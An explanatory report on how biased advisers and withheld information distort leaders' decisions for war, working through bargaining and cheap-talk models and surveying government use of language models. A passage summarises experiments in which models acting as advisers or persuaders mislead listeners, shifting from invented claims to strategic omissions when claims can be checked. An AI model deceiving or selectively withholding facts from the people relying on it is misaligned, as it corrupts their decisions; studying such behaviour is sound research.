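# Biased advisers and distorted information in decisions for war

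## What leaders need to know before choosing war

A decision to go to war usually rests with one person or a handful of people, and most of what they know about the enemy, their own forces and the terms on offer comes from others. Ministers, generals, ambassadors and intelligence agencies collect the facts, choose which ones to pass up, and often add a recommendation. In this report, the leader is the person who decides whether the state goes to war, and an adviser is anyone or anything that supplies the leader with information or recommendations, including a whole agency or, lately, a computer program. Most political scientists who study how this supply of information goes wrong start from the theory that war is a failed bargain.

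### War as a failed bargain

Scholars used to explain wars only by what the attacker wanted, such as territory, status or markets. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how scholars starting in the mid-1990s instead asked why the two governments hadn't avoided fighting by agreeing to the outcome it was likely to produce. Lake and Wan think this approach now prevails, though Lake co-wrote the textbook they cite as proof.

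The political scientist James Fearon set out the classic bargaining model of war in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as a strip of territory, and A's share can be anything from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. Each side also loses something by fighting, *cA* for A and *cB* for B, measured on the same scale. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B. A does better by accepting any share above *p* − *cA* than by fighting, and B does better by conceding any share below *p* + *cB*. Both sides prefer any settlement between these two values to war. This bargaining range has a width of *cA* + *cB*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

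Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. Each would win a war with probability 0.5 and suffer losses worth 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, or 0.8 in total, because fighting destroys 0.2. Both sides would do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. A change in military strength shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win with probability 0.8, the range is 0.7 to 0.9, and B still does better by accepting an unfavorable treaty in that range than by fighting a war it would probably lose.

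The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception) and that the prize can be divided. A throne cannot be divided, but governments can add money to a deal or trade one issue against another. As late as 1898, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

So a deal should exist, but leaders can still miss it if they disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at *p* and B puts its own at *r*. The bargaining range disappears once *p* + *r* − 1 exceeds the combined costs of war. With costs of 0.1 each, this happens if both sides rate their own chances a little above 0.6, because each then values war at more than half the prize, and no split gives both of them more than half.

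Rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces disagreements about who would win a war to private information, which one government has and the other lacks. In his example, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. It could hardly prove its strength by publishing its war plans, because Russia could then have prepared for them.

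War can also come when both sides agree on the odds of victory, because a leader may not know how much the opponent minds fighting. Suppose A's chance of victory is still 0.5 and its costs are still 0.1, but B's costs are either 0.1 (a resolute B) or 0.3 (a reluctant one). A's leader can demand 0.6, which either kind of B will barely accept. If he demands 0.8 instead, a reluctant B gives in but a resolute B fights, and the war is worth 0.4 to A. If *q* is the probability that B is reluctant, the larger demand is worth 0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 0.6 whenever *q* is above one half. At *q* = 0.6, the larger demand brings 0.64 on average and a 40 percent chance of war. A leader who understands all this may still take the gamble. The numbers are only illustrative, but Fearon proves more generally that when a leader cannot learn how resolute the other side is, and his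 own costs of war are not too large, his best demand carries some risk of war.

Leaders cannot reliably learn an opponent's resolve by asking, because a reluctant opponent has every reason to claim to be resolute. Such claims are cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them. In Fearon's model, one state makes the same demand whatever the other announces. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Acts such as mobilizing troops are more believable because a bluffer would be afraid to take them, but they can also bring war closer.

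Better information would not prevent every war. Fearon's other main explanation is that a state may refuse a good settlement because it expects the other side to grow stronger and break the agreement. No adviser can solve that problem. The discussion below covers wars in which someone's estimate was wrong.

### The state's knowledge and the leader's

So far, all these estimates have belonged to "state A", as though a state had one mind. Fearon acknowledges this simplification in his first footnote, where he grants that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, if cumbersome, label for his subject. But only individuals have opinions about *q*. An ambassador and an analyst may disagree about it, and the leader has only the information that reaches him.

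In the example above, suppose the intelligence service's evidence puts the chance of a reluctant opponent at 0.4, which makes the safe demand the better one, but the leader is told 0.6. He makes the bold demand, believing the risk of war is 40 percent when it is 60 percent. On average he ends up with 0.56, less than the 0.6 he could have had in peace. The enemy did nothing different, and the leader reasoned correctly from what he was told. If he is instead told 0.4 when the evidence supports 0.6, he keeps the peace but gives up a small part of the prize. Other theorists have since modelled an intelligence agency that deliberately distorts what the leader learns.

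There is some evidence that the information leaders receive depends on which advisers they listen to. Schub's *Informing the Leader* starts from the fact that leaders in a crisis have no time to gather information themselves, so they rely on advisers who head large bureaucracies. Some of these specialize in the adversary's military attributes, which are easier to assess, and others in its political attributes, which are harder. Schub used software and close reading to measure what advisers contributed in 5,400 texts from US crises of the Cold War. An adviser's post affected the kind of information he gave and how much uncertainty he conveyed, but not the policy he promoted, contrary to the usual theories of bureaucratic politics. The texts come from one country in one long rivalry, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. Still, it fits the bargaining model well. The chance of victory is largely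 a military question and the opponent's willingness to fight is largely a political one, so a leader who listens mainly to military specialists could get a firm answer about victory and learn very little about resolve, even if no one misled him.

Often someone has, though, or the leader has not been listening. Five failures need keeping apart:

- The adviser lacks the facts. The Tsar's top advisers in 1904 expected Japan to back down or lose, and most European observers shared their view of the military balance.
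- The adviser wants a different policy. Imagine a general who favours war and tells a hesitant president that the enemy will collapse in a week, when he privately expects it to take months.
- The adviser wants to please. Imagine an aide who knows that the president thinks the enemy is bluffing, and who brings him every report that points to a bluff and leaves the others in the drawer.
- The adviser fears punishment. Imagine an officer who reports a half-empty division as ready for battle because his predecessor reported the truth and lost his post.
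- The adviser is accurate and the leader ignores him. On 26 July 1914 the German ambassador in London, Lichnowsky, began to report that Britain might join France and Russia in a war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg speculated that London and Paris were answering what they took for a German bluff with a bluff of their own.

Advisers may withhold what they know because they want a different policy, want to please the leader or fear punishment. Leaders can also be wrong about the enemy because their advisers don't know the truth, or because they don't listen to advisers who do. These failures can look alike afterwards, but they need very different remedies. For example, more spies will not help when an officer is too frightened to report what he already knows, and a braver ambassador would not have helped Bethmann Hollweg.

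The distinction also changes what counts as irrational. The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed false optimism before wars partly on leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men. Fearon treats this as irrationality, which his theory does not cover, but telling a leader what he wants to hear may be a rational way for an adviser to keep his job. Lake and Wan report that scholars increasingly try to explain seemingly irrational wars by the incentives of the particular people involved, including those who inform the leader.

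### Language models in defence and foreign ministries

Governments have recently begun to get information from language models, of which ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are the best known. A language model is a computer program that responds to requests in ordinary language. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further on people's ratings of its answers and on written principles. Each stage can lead to failures like those described above. If the text lacks an important fact, the model can confidently give a wrong answer. Raters may reward answers that flatter them. The developer chooses the principles, and a leader might have chosen different ones.

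The fullest official record of language model use in government comes from the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the War Department. On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) announced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models to all its civilian employees, contractors and military personnel, beginning with a government version of Google's Gemini. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified material, and MeriTalk's *Marine Corps Adopts GenAI.mil Platform* confirms that classified documents are not allowed.

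Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported one million users after two months, and later releases from the department and its AI office reported 1.3 million after five months and 1.6 million after six. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer said the platform had had more than two million users in a single week. None of these figures measures how many people used the platform for work close to a decision about force. The department has since added ChatGPT and Grok, and Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes a release that lists "planning, policy, logistics and administration" among the uses of ChatGPT. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his staff that AI "should be your teammate."

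A second programme is closer to the decisions discussed here. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their systems on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making." Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) notes that officials left it unclear how they would use the new tools. A *Wall Street Journal* report, relayed by NDTV's *How Anthropic's Claude AI Helped US Bomb Iran*, gives some idea. According to the report, US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. These tasks are part of fighting a war rather than deciding whether to go to war.

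The two can be hard to tell apart, however, because a chatbot's answer can reach leaders as a person's work. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) summarizes a CNN report about an analyst at a US special operations command who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026. According to a fuller Russian summary, Tatar-inform's *CNN*, the chatbot's wrong answer went into an intelligence report, and armed troops were preparing to board the ship before officials looked into where the report had come from. CNN's sources were anonymous.

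There is less evidence about foreign ministries. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that language models are entering diplomatic as well as defence work. They add that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that such a promise does not cover the assessments and options those humans receive, both of which language models may shape.

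No public evidence shows that a head of government has relied on a language model when deciding on war. The nearest case is Donald Trump's. An official told *TIME* that in December 2025 Trump spent hours in the Oval Office with Elon Musk, asking questions to Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok's response was that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The next month Trump ordered the capture, and people celebrated in the streets.

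According to a single unnamed official cited by *TIME*, Trump consulted the chatbot Grok about capturing Maduro some weeks before he ordered the operation, and came away impressed. He was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked. *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that *TIME* printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Tomazin (2026) relays the story under a headline that goes well beyond it, *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*. Nobody has reported whether a different answer from Grok would have changed Trump's decision.

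## Why a gap in preferences makes advice vague

Enemies learn little from each other's cheap talk, but a leader should learn more from an adviser's, because the two usually want roughly the same thing and differ only over how much force to use to get it. The preference gap is the difference between what each would choose if both knew all the facts. Given the same facts, a hawkish adviser would use more force than the leader, and a dovish one would use less.

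Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a leader who knows his adviser's preferences differ slightly from his own still can't correct for the gap well enough to recover everything the adviser knows. The adviser's reports become vague, and a wider gap makes them vaguer.

### Why full honesty breaks down

Let θ be the amount of force the facts warrant, from 0 (none) to 1 (an all-out attack). The adviser knows θ, but the leader starts out thinking every value equally likely. The adviser sends a message, which is cheap talk, and the leader then chooses a level of force, *a*. The leader's loss is (*a* − θ)², so he wants *a* to equal θ, and doubling his error quadruples his loss. The adviser's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so he wants the leader to choose θ + *b*, where *b* is the preference gap. The gap is positive for a hawk, and both men know its size. This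 is the simplest version of a model that economists still build on, as in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025).

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the leader believes whatever number he hears. If the facts warrant 0.4, the hawk wants 0.5, so he reports 0.5. A leader who expects this could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the hawk would add 0.2. A more elaborate code doesn't help, because as long as each value of θ has its own message and the leader can decode it, the hawk will send the message for θ + 0.1.

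The argument works only if the hawkish adviser can exaggerate a little. In Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the gap in preferences is 3/16. An adviser who knows that θ is 0 does better by claiming 1/4, because the leader's choice is then 1/16 away from what the adviser wants instead of 3/16. If the gap were below 1/8, even the smallest exaggeration would leave the leader's choice further from what the adviser wants than the truth would, so the adviser would tell the truth.

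Coarse messages work because the hawk can't use them to tell small lies. Of any two levels of force that the leader might choose after hearing from him, the hawk prefers the one closer to θ + *b*, so he wants the lower one when θ is below some cutoff and the higher one when θ is above it. The leader can therefore learn from the hawk's messages only which of several intervals θ lies in, and responds with the midpoint of that interval. The leader's possible choices must also be at least 2*b* apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands.

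With a gap of 0.1, the hawk can send two messages, "low" and "high". Suppose they split the range at 0.5, so that the leader chooses 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". If the facts warrant 0.45, the hawk wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so he says "high". He does the same whenever θ is above 0.4. Once the leader realizes this, he lowers his choices to 0.2 and 0.7, and the hawk starts saying "high" above 0.35. Each adjustment is half the size of the one before, and the cutoff settles at 0.3. The leader now chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A hawk who knows that θ is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two, so he has no reason to shift the cutoff further.

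The leader is better off than he would be without advice, but much worse off than if he knew θ. When θ is spread evenly over an interval of length *L*, choosing the midpoint gives an average squared error of *L*²/12, which is 0.0075 after "low" and about 0.041 after "high". The adviser says "high" 70 percent of the time, so the leader's expected loss is about 0.031. Without an adviser, he would choose 0.5 every time and lose about 0.083 on average. If he knew θ, he would lose nothing.

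*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule from the same reasoning. The hawk is indifferent at each cutoff only if every interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length *s*, their lengths add up to *Ns* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *s* has to be positive, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. At a gap of 0.1, three messages are impossible because this expression equals 1.2. Two messages require *b* to be below 1/4, so the adviser can convey nothing when *b* is 1/4 or more.

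| Preference gap *b* | Most messages possible | Lengths of the intervals, lowest first | Leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.02 up to 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

The losses in the table are the smallest the leader can hope for. Wolitzky points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser's messages mean nothing. If the leader ignores everything the adviser says, the adviser has no reason to make his messages informative, so the leader is right to ignore them. Even a leader and adviser whose preferences differ only slightly could therefore end up with no useful communication.

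The hawk's "low" message is more precise than his "high" message. In the example, a leader who hears "low" is never wrong by more than 0.15, while after "high" he can be wrong by as much as 0.35. The hawk is always tempted to overstate how much force is needed, so the leader can take him almost at his word when he says that little is needed. This is part of the reason a warning from a hawk is valuable. For a dove, "high" is the more precise message. All this assumes that the adviser gets his information without effort or expense. In Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, getting information does require effort or expense, and the pattern can then reverse.

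### What a known gap costs

In this model, a leader who knows how hawkish his adviser is learns less than the adviser knows, but he doesn't use too much force on average. He chooses 0.15 in 30 percent of cases and 0.65 in the other 70 percent, which averages out at 0.5, the amount the facts warrant on average. He still makes mistakes in individual cases, but they cancel out. For example, he chooses 0.65 whether θ is 0.35 or 0.95, which is far too much force in the first case and far too little in the second. Wolitzky's lecture contains the general argument. After each message, the leader chooses the average of the values of θ that could have led to it, so the average of all his choices has to equal the average of θ.

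The hawk loses as well. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note in *Noisy talk* that the adviser's expected loss is always the leader's plus *b*². In the example, the hawk's expected loss is about 0.041. If he could bind himself to tell the truth, the leader would choose θ every time and the hawk would lose only 0.01. He would gladly make that promise, but he would have a reason to break it as soon as he learned θ.

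If the leader let the hawk decide, the hawk would choose 0.1 too much force every time, and the leader would lose only 0.01. That is less than a third of what he loses by making the decision himself on vague advice, so a vague report from a well-informed hawk can hurt the leader more than the hawk's bias would. Even so, few leaders would hand over a decision for war, and one who minds small excesses of force more than the formula implies would be right not to.

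A better way of passing messages helps the leader only slightly. Blume and colleagues show that he can gain if messages occasionally go astray. He then has to allow for the chance that a "low" message reached him by mistake, so he responds to it with slightly more force, which makes the hawk more willing to say "low" when it's true. With a gap of 0.1 and one message in 126 going astray, the hawk can use three messages instead of two, and the leader's expected loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. No mediator or other way of passing messages could do better, as long as the leader keeps the decision and cannot check what he hears.

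### Where lasting optimism comes from

Leaders have entered wars expecting them to go much better than they did. In the model's terms, they overestimated how much force the facts warranted. A hawkish adviser can contribute to this error, but only if something else is also wrong.

The leader may underestimate the gap. Suppose he thinks the adviser is neutral, but the adviser wants 0.1 more force than he does. The leader takes "low" to mean that θ is below 0.5 and chooses 0.25, and he takes "high" to mean that it is above 0.5 and chooses 0.75. The adviser says "high" whenever θ is above 0.4, so the leader uses 0.55 on average when 0.5 would be right. If he suspects a gap of 0.05, his average is still 0.525. He could discover his mistake by comparing past advice with what turned out to be true, but few leaders fight enough wars to do that.

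A leader may also not know how big the gap is. Migrow and colleagues observe that elected leaders have to make their views public, while unelected advisers often keep theirs to themselves. Suppose a leader gives even odds that his adviser is neutral or wants 0.2 more force than he does, and that these odds are correct. If the adviser uses two messages, the leader's best choices of force are about 0.17 and 0.65. A leader then uses about 0.55 on average if his adviser is a hawk, and about 0.45 if his adviser is neutral. These errors cancel out over many leaders, but a leader who keeps the same hawk for years without noticing the bias will keep using too much force on average.

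A third possibility is that the leader knows about the gap and believes the adviser anyway. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, defines such credulity as trusting messages too much despite knowing what the sender stands to gain. If a hawk reports the level of force he would like and a credulous leader acts on it, the leader uses 0.1 too much almost every time. Laboratory experiments suggest that real people are partly like this. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys these experiments and reports that senders reveal more than the theory predicts and that receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight. But receivers sometimes discount what they hear too heavily, so a particular leader may not be credulous.

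Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the adviser in Sobel and Crawford's game. They told each model the value of θ, the size of its bias and how it would be scored, then asked it for a message. The models almost always reported θ plus their own bias instead of using coarse messages. With a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Instructions to maximize their own score made almost no difference. The listener was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages and the true values of θ, so it learned to subtract the bias and lost almost nothing. A person who took the same reports at face value would have chosen too high a number nearly every time.

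These models were playing an abstract game with a bias that the researchers had spelled out for them, which is very different from advising a government. The researchers also corrected an error in their analysis that had reversed their main conclusion, and they left one model out of the pooled results because it so often broke the required format. Still, the result shows that the same report can be harmless to a listener who knows the adviser's bias and misleading to one who doesn't.

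### Evidence the leader can check

The adviser described so far can only make claims, without evidence to support them. Many advisers also have evidence that the leader can have someone examine, such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages or captured documents. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, economists usually treat this as a separate kind of problem, in which the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie.

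The best-known result comes from the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published it separately in 1981. An adviser who wants as much force as possible whatever the facts are would say the same thing in every case, so his words are useless to the leader. But suppose he has a report that proves the value of θ, and the leader knows he has it. If the leader took silence to mean an average value of 0.5, the adviser would show him any report above 0.5. Silence would then mean that θ was below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so the adviser would do better to show reports between 0.25 and 0.5 too. He would then show those between 0.125 and 0.25 for the same reason, and so on down. In the end the leader treats silence as the worst possible news for the adviser's case, and the adviser shows him every report, so even an extreme hawk whose words are useless can be a good source of documents.

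That works only if the leader knows what information the adviser has. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that company managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts because shareholders can't be sure the manager has a forecast to disclose, so they can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

Suppose there is a three-quarters chance that the hawk has a report. He then shows it if θ is above 1/3 and hides it otherwise, so the leader hears nothing half the time. In half of those cases the hawk has no report, and θ is 0.5 on average. In the other half he is hiding one, and θ is 1/6 on average. The leader's best guess after silence is therefore 1/3, and a hawk with a report below that figure gains by hiding it. If the hidden report puts θ at 0.05, the leader uses more than six times as much force as the facts warrant.

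With checkable evidence, the leader learns the high values of θ exactly and the low ones hardly at all, whereas with cheap talk the hawk's "low" message was the precise one. The leader in this example is still right on average because he allows for the chance that the adviser is hiding a report. If he instead takes silence to mean that no report exists, he chooses 0.5 whenever he hears nothing. The hawk then hides every report below 0.5, and the leader's average choice rises to about 0.59.

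The same thing can happen when an adviser has many pieces of evidence and chooses which to present. An intelligence chief might have ten reports on the enemy's army, four describing it as weak and six as strong, and brief the leader only on the four. If the leader knows there are ten, he can guess that the other six describe a strong army, but if he thinks there are only four, he will conclude that the sources agree. Checking the four reports wouldn't help him, since they are all genuine. He needs to know how many reports came in. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep such information secret, even from much of their own government, but greater secrecy makes selective briefing easier.

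Some experimental evidence, again from language models, suggests that checking changes how advisers mislead. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had models try to persuade other models in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The receiving model could check a limited number of claims, and each check reduced its payoff. A sender caught lying about a checkable fact was penalized. The senders' tactics depended on what the receiver could check, and when claims had to be verifiable, they shifted from making things up to leaving things out. The experiment's penalties made lying unattractive and omission safe, so this shift is not very surprising. An adviser to a head of government faces much the same incentives if he could lose his post for a false statement but not for an incomplete one.

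## How information withheld from a leader can cause a war

The formula used so far measures only how far vague advice leads a leader from the right level of force. In a crisis, an opponent can also refuse the leader's terms, so even a reasonable guess by the leader can end in war.

In *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) models a leader who depends on an intelligence agency to tell him how strong his own army is. The agency values victory more than he does, so it describes a mediocre army in the same words as a strong one. He then demands too much, and the opponent, who knows how strong the army really is, refuses and fights.

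Davis labelled the paper an "Extremely Preliminary Draft", and it has slips, such as naming the wrong state in its main proposition. Davis still listed it as a working paper in 2023, and no later version seems to have appeared. But the model is simple enough to check by hand.

### The model in numbers

Two states dispute a prize worth 1. The leader of one state makes a single offer, and the opponent either accepts it or fights. Each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength, and war costs each side 0.1. Davis uses only algebra, so the following numbers are illustrative. The opponent's strength is 1, and the leader's army is strong (3), medium (1) or weak (0). The opponent and the agency know which, but the leader doesn't. The agency values victory at 1.5 instead of 1, but it values a peaceful settlement as the leader does.

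| Leader's army | Chance of victory | Least the opponent will accept | What the leader then keeps | War's value to the leader | War's value to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.025 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Weak | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

In every row, a settlement is worth more to the leader than war, as Fearon's bargaining range implies. A leader who knew his army's strength would offer the least the opponent would accept, and there would be no war.

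The agency tells the truth about a weak army, because it doesn't want to fight a war it would certainly lose. If the army is medium, an honest report leads to a settlement worth 0.60 to the agency, while a war is worth 0.65. A leader who believed his army was strong would offer only 0.15, and the opponent would refuse. The agency therefore says "strong" whether the army is strong or medium. The leader understands this, so he learns from the report only that his army isn't weak.

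Suppose that, given this report, the leader's army is strong with probability 0.6 and medium with probability 0.4. If he offers 0.40, the opponent accepts in either case and he keeps 0.60. If he offers 0.15, he keeps 0.85 when his army is strong and fights a war worth 0.40 to him when it is medium, for an average of 0.67. He therefore offers 0.15, and war follows in the 40 percent of these cases in which his army is medium.

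With an honest agency, the leader would have kept 0.75 on average and never fought. Each war leaves him 0.20 worse off than the settlement he could have had, and the agency gains only 0.05. The opponent gets 0.40 either way. The agency gets its war only when the army is mediocre. It would like even more to fight when the army is strong, but then the opponent accepts the leader's offer.

Davis also shows that if the agency values victory as much as the leader does, it can report truthfully every time, and the two states always settle.

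### How biased the agency has to be

A slightly hawkish agency would have no reason to lie here. It gains from calling a medium army strong only if it values victory at more than 1.4, because at exactly 1.4 war and settlement are both worth 0.60 to it. If war cost each side 0.2, the threshold would rise to 1.8. As in Wolitzky's example, even the smallest available lie is too big to benefit an adviser whose preferences are close to the leader's.

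Davis models only hawkish agencies. In the same model, an agency that valued victory at less than 1 would always be honest, because telling the truth brings peace on the best available terms. Another kind of dove, one that wanted the opponent to get a larger share, might report a strong army as medium. This could lead to war if the leader came to distrust such reports. If he was then correctly told that his army was medium, he might assume it was strong and offer the opponent 0.15.

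Even with a very hawkish agency, war isn't certain. The lower offer is worthwhile only if the probability that the army is strong is above 4/9. Below that, the leader offers 0.40 and keeps the peace, though he gives away 0.25 more than he needed to whenever his army is strong. The agency's bias is therefore dangerous mainly when the leader already has good reason to think his army is strong.

### What the opponent knows

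Davis calls it "implausible" that an opponent would know the leader's army better than the leader does, and assumes it only to show that ignorance about one's own side can be enough to cause a war. But it could happen if, for example, foreign spies knew how many of an army's tanks were broken while its own officers reported them all as working.

Without this assumption, the war in the example does not happen. Suppose the opponent also knows only that the army is strong with probability 0.6 and medium otherwise. He then expects war to be worth 0.25 to him, so the leader offers 0.25 and they settle. The leader keeps 0.75, the same as his average with an honest agency, so his ignorance does him no harm as long as the opponent shares it.

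*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where the state receiving an offer doesn't know its own strength, but can pay to find out through secret exercises or weapons tests. If finding out costs too much, neither side knows and there is peace. If it costs little, the state always finds out, and fights if it is too strong to accept the offer. The risk of war is highest when the cost is in between. One reason is that the side making the offer can't tell whether the other has learned its own strength, and may offer too little to a state that hasn't.

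It is easier to imagine an agency misleading the leader about the enemy's army, because then nobody has to know the leader's own army better than he does. Davis claims that the argument covers this case too, but doesn't work it out. The claim holds because the calculations depend only on the chance of victory. The opponent's army can be weak, medium or overwhelming, with the leader's chances of victory again set at 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The opponent knows how strong his army is, the agency learns this from its spies, and the leader knows only what the agency reports. If the agency now describes a medium enemy as weak, all the numbers are the same as before.

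### A second source

The leader in Davis's model has nobody else to ask. In the example, a perfectly reliable second source would raise his average from 0.67 to 0.75 and prevent every war.

An unreliable source can make war less or more likely, depending on what the leader believed beforehand. Suppose the leader can also ask an inspector who is right 70 percent of the time. If the army is strong with probability 0.6, a report of "medium" lowers that probability to 0.39, and the leader makes the safe offer. The overall risk of war falls from 40 percent to 12 percent. But if the probability starts at 0.4, the leader would always make the safe offer without the inspector. A report of "strong" raises the probability to 0.61 and leads him to offer only 0.15, so the overall risk of war rises from zero to 18 percent. He still does better on average, with 0.634 instead of 0.60, because the expected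 gain from the lower offer outweighs the expected loss from war.

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that a few unreliable signals about relative strength can make war more likely than no signals would. In the very long run, however, more information makes peace more likely.

A leader might instead stop listening. Davis speculates that Donald Trump may have had a strategic reason to ignore briefings in his first term, because many of his senior advisers didn't share his aims. According to a press story Davis cites, Trump's adviser Gary Cohn took papers from Trump's desk to keep him from leaving trade deals. Davis grants that much of Trump's behaviour probably had other causes.

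The model gives little support to ignoring advisers completely, because even a very hawkish agency reports a weak army truthfully. Suppose the army has a one-in-five chance of being weak, and the other odds are as before. A leader who listens to the agency goes to war 32 percent of the time. If he ignores it, he does best by always offering 0.15, and he goes to war 52 percent of the time, sometimes with an army that can't win.

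### The dispute over mutual optimism

Political scientists call it mutual optimism when both sides rate their chances in a war so highly that no settlement satisfies both. Blainey thought wars usually begin this way.

Fey and Ramsay objected in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational leaders would learn from each other's willingness to fight. They compare war to a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might bet on a 4, because it beats three numbers and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way and bets only on a 4 or higher, so her 4 can at best tie. Once neither will bet on a 4, a 5 can't win either. That leaves only 6s, which always tie, so neither will pay the fee to bet.

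Fey and Ramsay prove the same for war, assuming that both sides start from the same beliefs, that both must choose to fight, and that either can choose a settlement instead. Averaged over all the situations in which war would break out, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares in a settlement. Since war also costs them something, they can't both do better by fighting than by settling. If two leaders about to go to war had a hot line, one of them would want to call with an offer that the other would accept.

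They therefore doubt that mutual optimism explains the First World War. They quote Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who feared Russia's growing power and wanted to fight while Germany "could still emerge fairly well from the struggle." But Moltke was an adviser, so the quotation is better evidence of what he wanted than of what Germany's leaders believed.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay had assumed one side could impose peace on another that would rather fight. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and war costs each 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. If a settlement gives the first side 0.8 and the second 0.2, the second would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions the first can prevent the war. This is a serious weakness, because a state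 that could always prevent war by talking would never have to concede anything.

In Slantchev and Tarar's model, an uninformed state makes an offer and an informed one accepts or refuses, much as in Davis's. War breaks out exactly when the uninformed state is confident and the informed one is strong, which they call mutual optimism. Davis's war fits that definition but isn't mutual optimism in Blainey's sense, because the opponent's estimate is correct and the two sides could still agree. After the report of "strong", the leader expects 0.55 from war and the opponent, facing a medium army, expects 0.40. These add up to less than 1, so both would prefer some settlements to war, but the leader fights because he gambled on getting more.

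In this example, whether war occurs also depends on who makes the final offer. If the opponent made it, he could ask for 0.45 whatever he knew, and the leader would accept. With war costs of only 0.05 each, this would no longer work, because the two sides would expect 0.60 and 0.45 from war, which add up to more than the whole prize. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) proves that when states are unsure of each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, every bargaining procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) also concludes that no procedure can guarantee peace when one side knows more about the balance of power.

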